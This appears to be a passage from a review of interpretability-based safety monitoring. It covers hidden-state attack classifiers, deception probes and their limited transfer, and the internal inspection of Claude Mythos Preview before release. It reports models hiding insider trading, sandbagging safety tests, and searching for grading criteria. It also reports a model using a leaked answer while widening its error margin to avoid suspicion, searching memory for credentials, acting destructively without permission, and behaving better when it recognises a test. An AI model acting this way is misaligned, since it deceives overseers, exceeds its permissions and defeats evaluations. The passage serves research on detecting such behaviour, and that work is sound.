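The classifier and Flash also make different mistakes. The classifier missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, while Flash missed 14%. But the classifier flagged only 7% of short, harmless questions about security, compared with 14% for Flash. It therefore makes sense to let the classifier decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Flash. When Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of cases to Flash, the error was lower than with either one alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. None of the methods, including the language models,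 reliably caught deliberately disguised requests.

These results show that the middle layer contains enough information to predict which requests experts would label as attacks. They don't show how Gemini recognises an attack or whether its answer depends on this information.

Google's figures concern its own model, Gemini, and outsiders can't repeat the test without access to its hidden states. But Meyoyan and Del Corro found similar savings with an open model. They trained a classifier with 35 million weights on hidden states from Llama-3.2-3B, using one collection of prompts, and tested it on toxic prompts from another. Its F1 score was 72.9, compared with 70.8 for WildGuard, a separate safety model with 7 billion parameters, and 68.3 for GPT-4. They took the WildGuard and GPT-4 scores from earlier papers. Their classifier scored nearly 12 points higher when the training and test prompts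 came from the same collection.

### Classifiers for deception

A monitor for deception has to work in situations nobody has foreseen. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. A language model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and in both cases the same simple statement follows as its answer. A linear classifier learns to identify the instruction from the model's hidden states. The training data leaves out the last five tokens of each answer so that the classifier can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

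The classifier also worked in very different situations, such as when a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the classifier's AUC on strategic deception was 0.96 to 0.999.

Later tests were less encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B and got an average AUC of 0.689 on ten datasets. The AUC was 0.984 where the prompt openly told Gemma to lie, but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on one set of lies told under pressure. Trying other pairs of instructions and choosing the best one on separate data raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797, but nobody could make that choice in advance for an unknown kind of deception.

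Classifiers trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The hidden states therefore did differ between honest and deceptive answers, but not in the way the original classifier had learned. These high scores may partly reflect irrelevant differences within a dataset, like the question marks that distinguished harmless requests.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why the results vary so much. In the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the instruction differs. The best AUC was 0.992 on a test set where this is also true, but 0.706 on a set of role-playing scenarios where the deception is in the answers themselves. The classifier from 2025 had reached 0.964 on these scenarios using Llama 3.3 70B, and the paper gives that model's size as a plausible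 reason for the higher score.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, blames narrow training data instead. Probes trained on examples in more varied styles had an average AUC of about 0.98 on unfamiliar styles, for both the 4- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models. But an unfamiliar style is a smaller change than an unfamiliar kind of lie, so this result doesn't settle whether narrow training data is to blame.

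PCA may also help classifiers generalise. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model different personas and found the leading principal components of the resulting hidden states. Classifiers trained on only these components carried over to new datasets better than classifiers trained on the full hidden states.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied classifiers for truth in Llama 3.3 70B, using five types of statement, including definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. A classifier trained on one type usually worked on the others, but the AUC was only about 0.55 for *sycophantic lies*. To collect these, the researchers asked Llama science questions twice, the second time adding a message from a user who claimed to be an expert and gave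 an answer. They counted it as a lie if Llama switched to the user's answer. Llama may sometimes have treated the expert's opinion as evidence, in which case it wasn't lying and the classifier was right.

They could predict almost exactly how well a classifier would transfer. For classifiers with weights w_A and w_B, they calculated

(w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the weights. The formula gives the correlation between the two classifiers' scores on the test data, so the close fit is not surprising. It also can't warn anyone about an unforeseen situation, because one of the two classifiers must already have been through training on that situation.

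A single classifier trained on all the types of statement and lie did well on each type. But when Ying and colleagues moved Llama's hidden states along a general direction like this classifier's, the model's answers became slightly worse, while moving them along directions specific to one type of statement made it more confident in correct answers. The best direction for a monitor may therefore be one that Llama hardly uses, though this doesn't matter if the monitor only has to detect lies.

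### What hidden states add to other signals

A classifier can be accurate and still add little to what a company could learn from the model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to error prediction. They first predicted errors from everything else they had: the prompt, the answer, the probabilities of its tokens and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added a linear classifier's score computed from the hidden states.

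In one task, the models had to give the catalogue number of a type of cyberattack or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. The other task was a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The table gives the AUC for detecting errors.

| Model and task | Other signals | Hidden states alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, catalogue numbers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 |
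| Llama 3.1 8B, catalogue numbers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 |

Hidden states alone did best on the catalogue numbers, but they also added least there. Extracting them differently raised the gain for Qwen from 0.0016 to 0.0043, which is still small. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the gain was about 0.039.

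The gain on catalogue numbers is small partly because there was little room for improvement. For Qwen, the number alone gave an AUC of 0.98. In all four rows, adding hidden states closed between 14% and 17% of the gap to a perfect score, so their contribution differs less between the tasks than the raw gains do. Hidden states are also available after one answer, whereas measuring agreement between answers requires the model to answer the same question several times. On the multiple-choice questions, hidden states alone did slightly better than all the other signals together.

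### Inspecting a model before release

Monitoring looks for known dangers. Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to find problems that nobody has thought of, and browsing internal features might reveal them. Anthropic tried sparse autoencoder features and related tools in its review of Claude Opus 4.6. It reported a larger effort in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card describes a model and its safety tests). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 also includes a section on the model's internals.

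For Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed concepts such as deception and cheating on tasks, and looked for features that corresponded to them. The researchers added other features they noticed while reading transcripts. They then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's activity exceeded the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

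This procedure was only partly open-ended. For concepts on the original list, an ordinary classifier might have worked as well or better, judging by earlier benchmarks of sparse autoencoders. But the flagged transcripts also contained behaviour nobody had specified. In one, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. The result was acceptable, but a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

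Features also helped to show when the model's behaviour changed during an episode. The model had been told not to read certain database records, but it ran a search that was too broad and displayed the answer to its task. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it exposed the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and the model then used the answer and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Its written reasoning mentioned this plan, so a reader could have discovered the deception without looking at features.

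To test what the features do, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model was running. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and similar credentials. Weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model stop searching and try ordinary methods. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue. Someone who knew only the feature's label would probably have expected strengthening it to increase the searching.

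The most surprising result came from testing a large set of directions for emotions and character traits, along with features. The researchers took real transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, cut them off just before that point, and let the model continue. Strengthening directions for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while directions for frustration or caution had the opposite effect. The observational evidence supports this result, since in transcripts without any intervention the positive directions were more active just before destructive actions than before harmless ones in similar situations. Anthropic's explanation is that negative emotions make the model stop and think, as they do in people, but this is still a conjecture.

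Anthropic also used an *activation verbaliser*, a language model that turns a hidden state into a written description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that a second model reconstructs the hidden state from the description, and that training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. An accurate reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the hidden state, but not that every statement in it is true. Anthropic warns in the system card that the verbaliser may invent details.

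In simulated safety tests, the verbaliser's descriptions or the model's own words suggested in 7.6% of turns that the model recognised a test, usually without saying so. The same was true of only seven of about 2,700 turns from real use within the company. A direction computed from prompts that did or didn't mention a test agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Weakening directions related to tests and monitoring in an earlier version of the model moderately increased bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them.

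Much of this evidence comes from selected episodes and early versions of the model. The researchers also struggled to explain why some kinds of bad behaviour became more common during training. The effects of individual features often changed as training went on, and changes in the features' activation didn't clearly match their effects. In some cases, the researchers found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour.

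All these findings come from the company that built the model. An outside review of another of its system cards, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, praises the card's thoroughness but argues that some of its verdicts are too confident. One of its objections is that most of the evaluators are models from the same family as the one under review, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The same objection applies to Mythos Preview, because Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and an earlier version of Mythos Preview served as the verbaliser.
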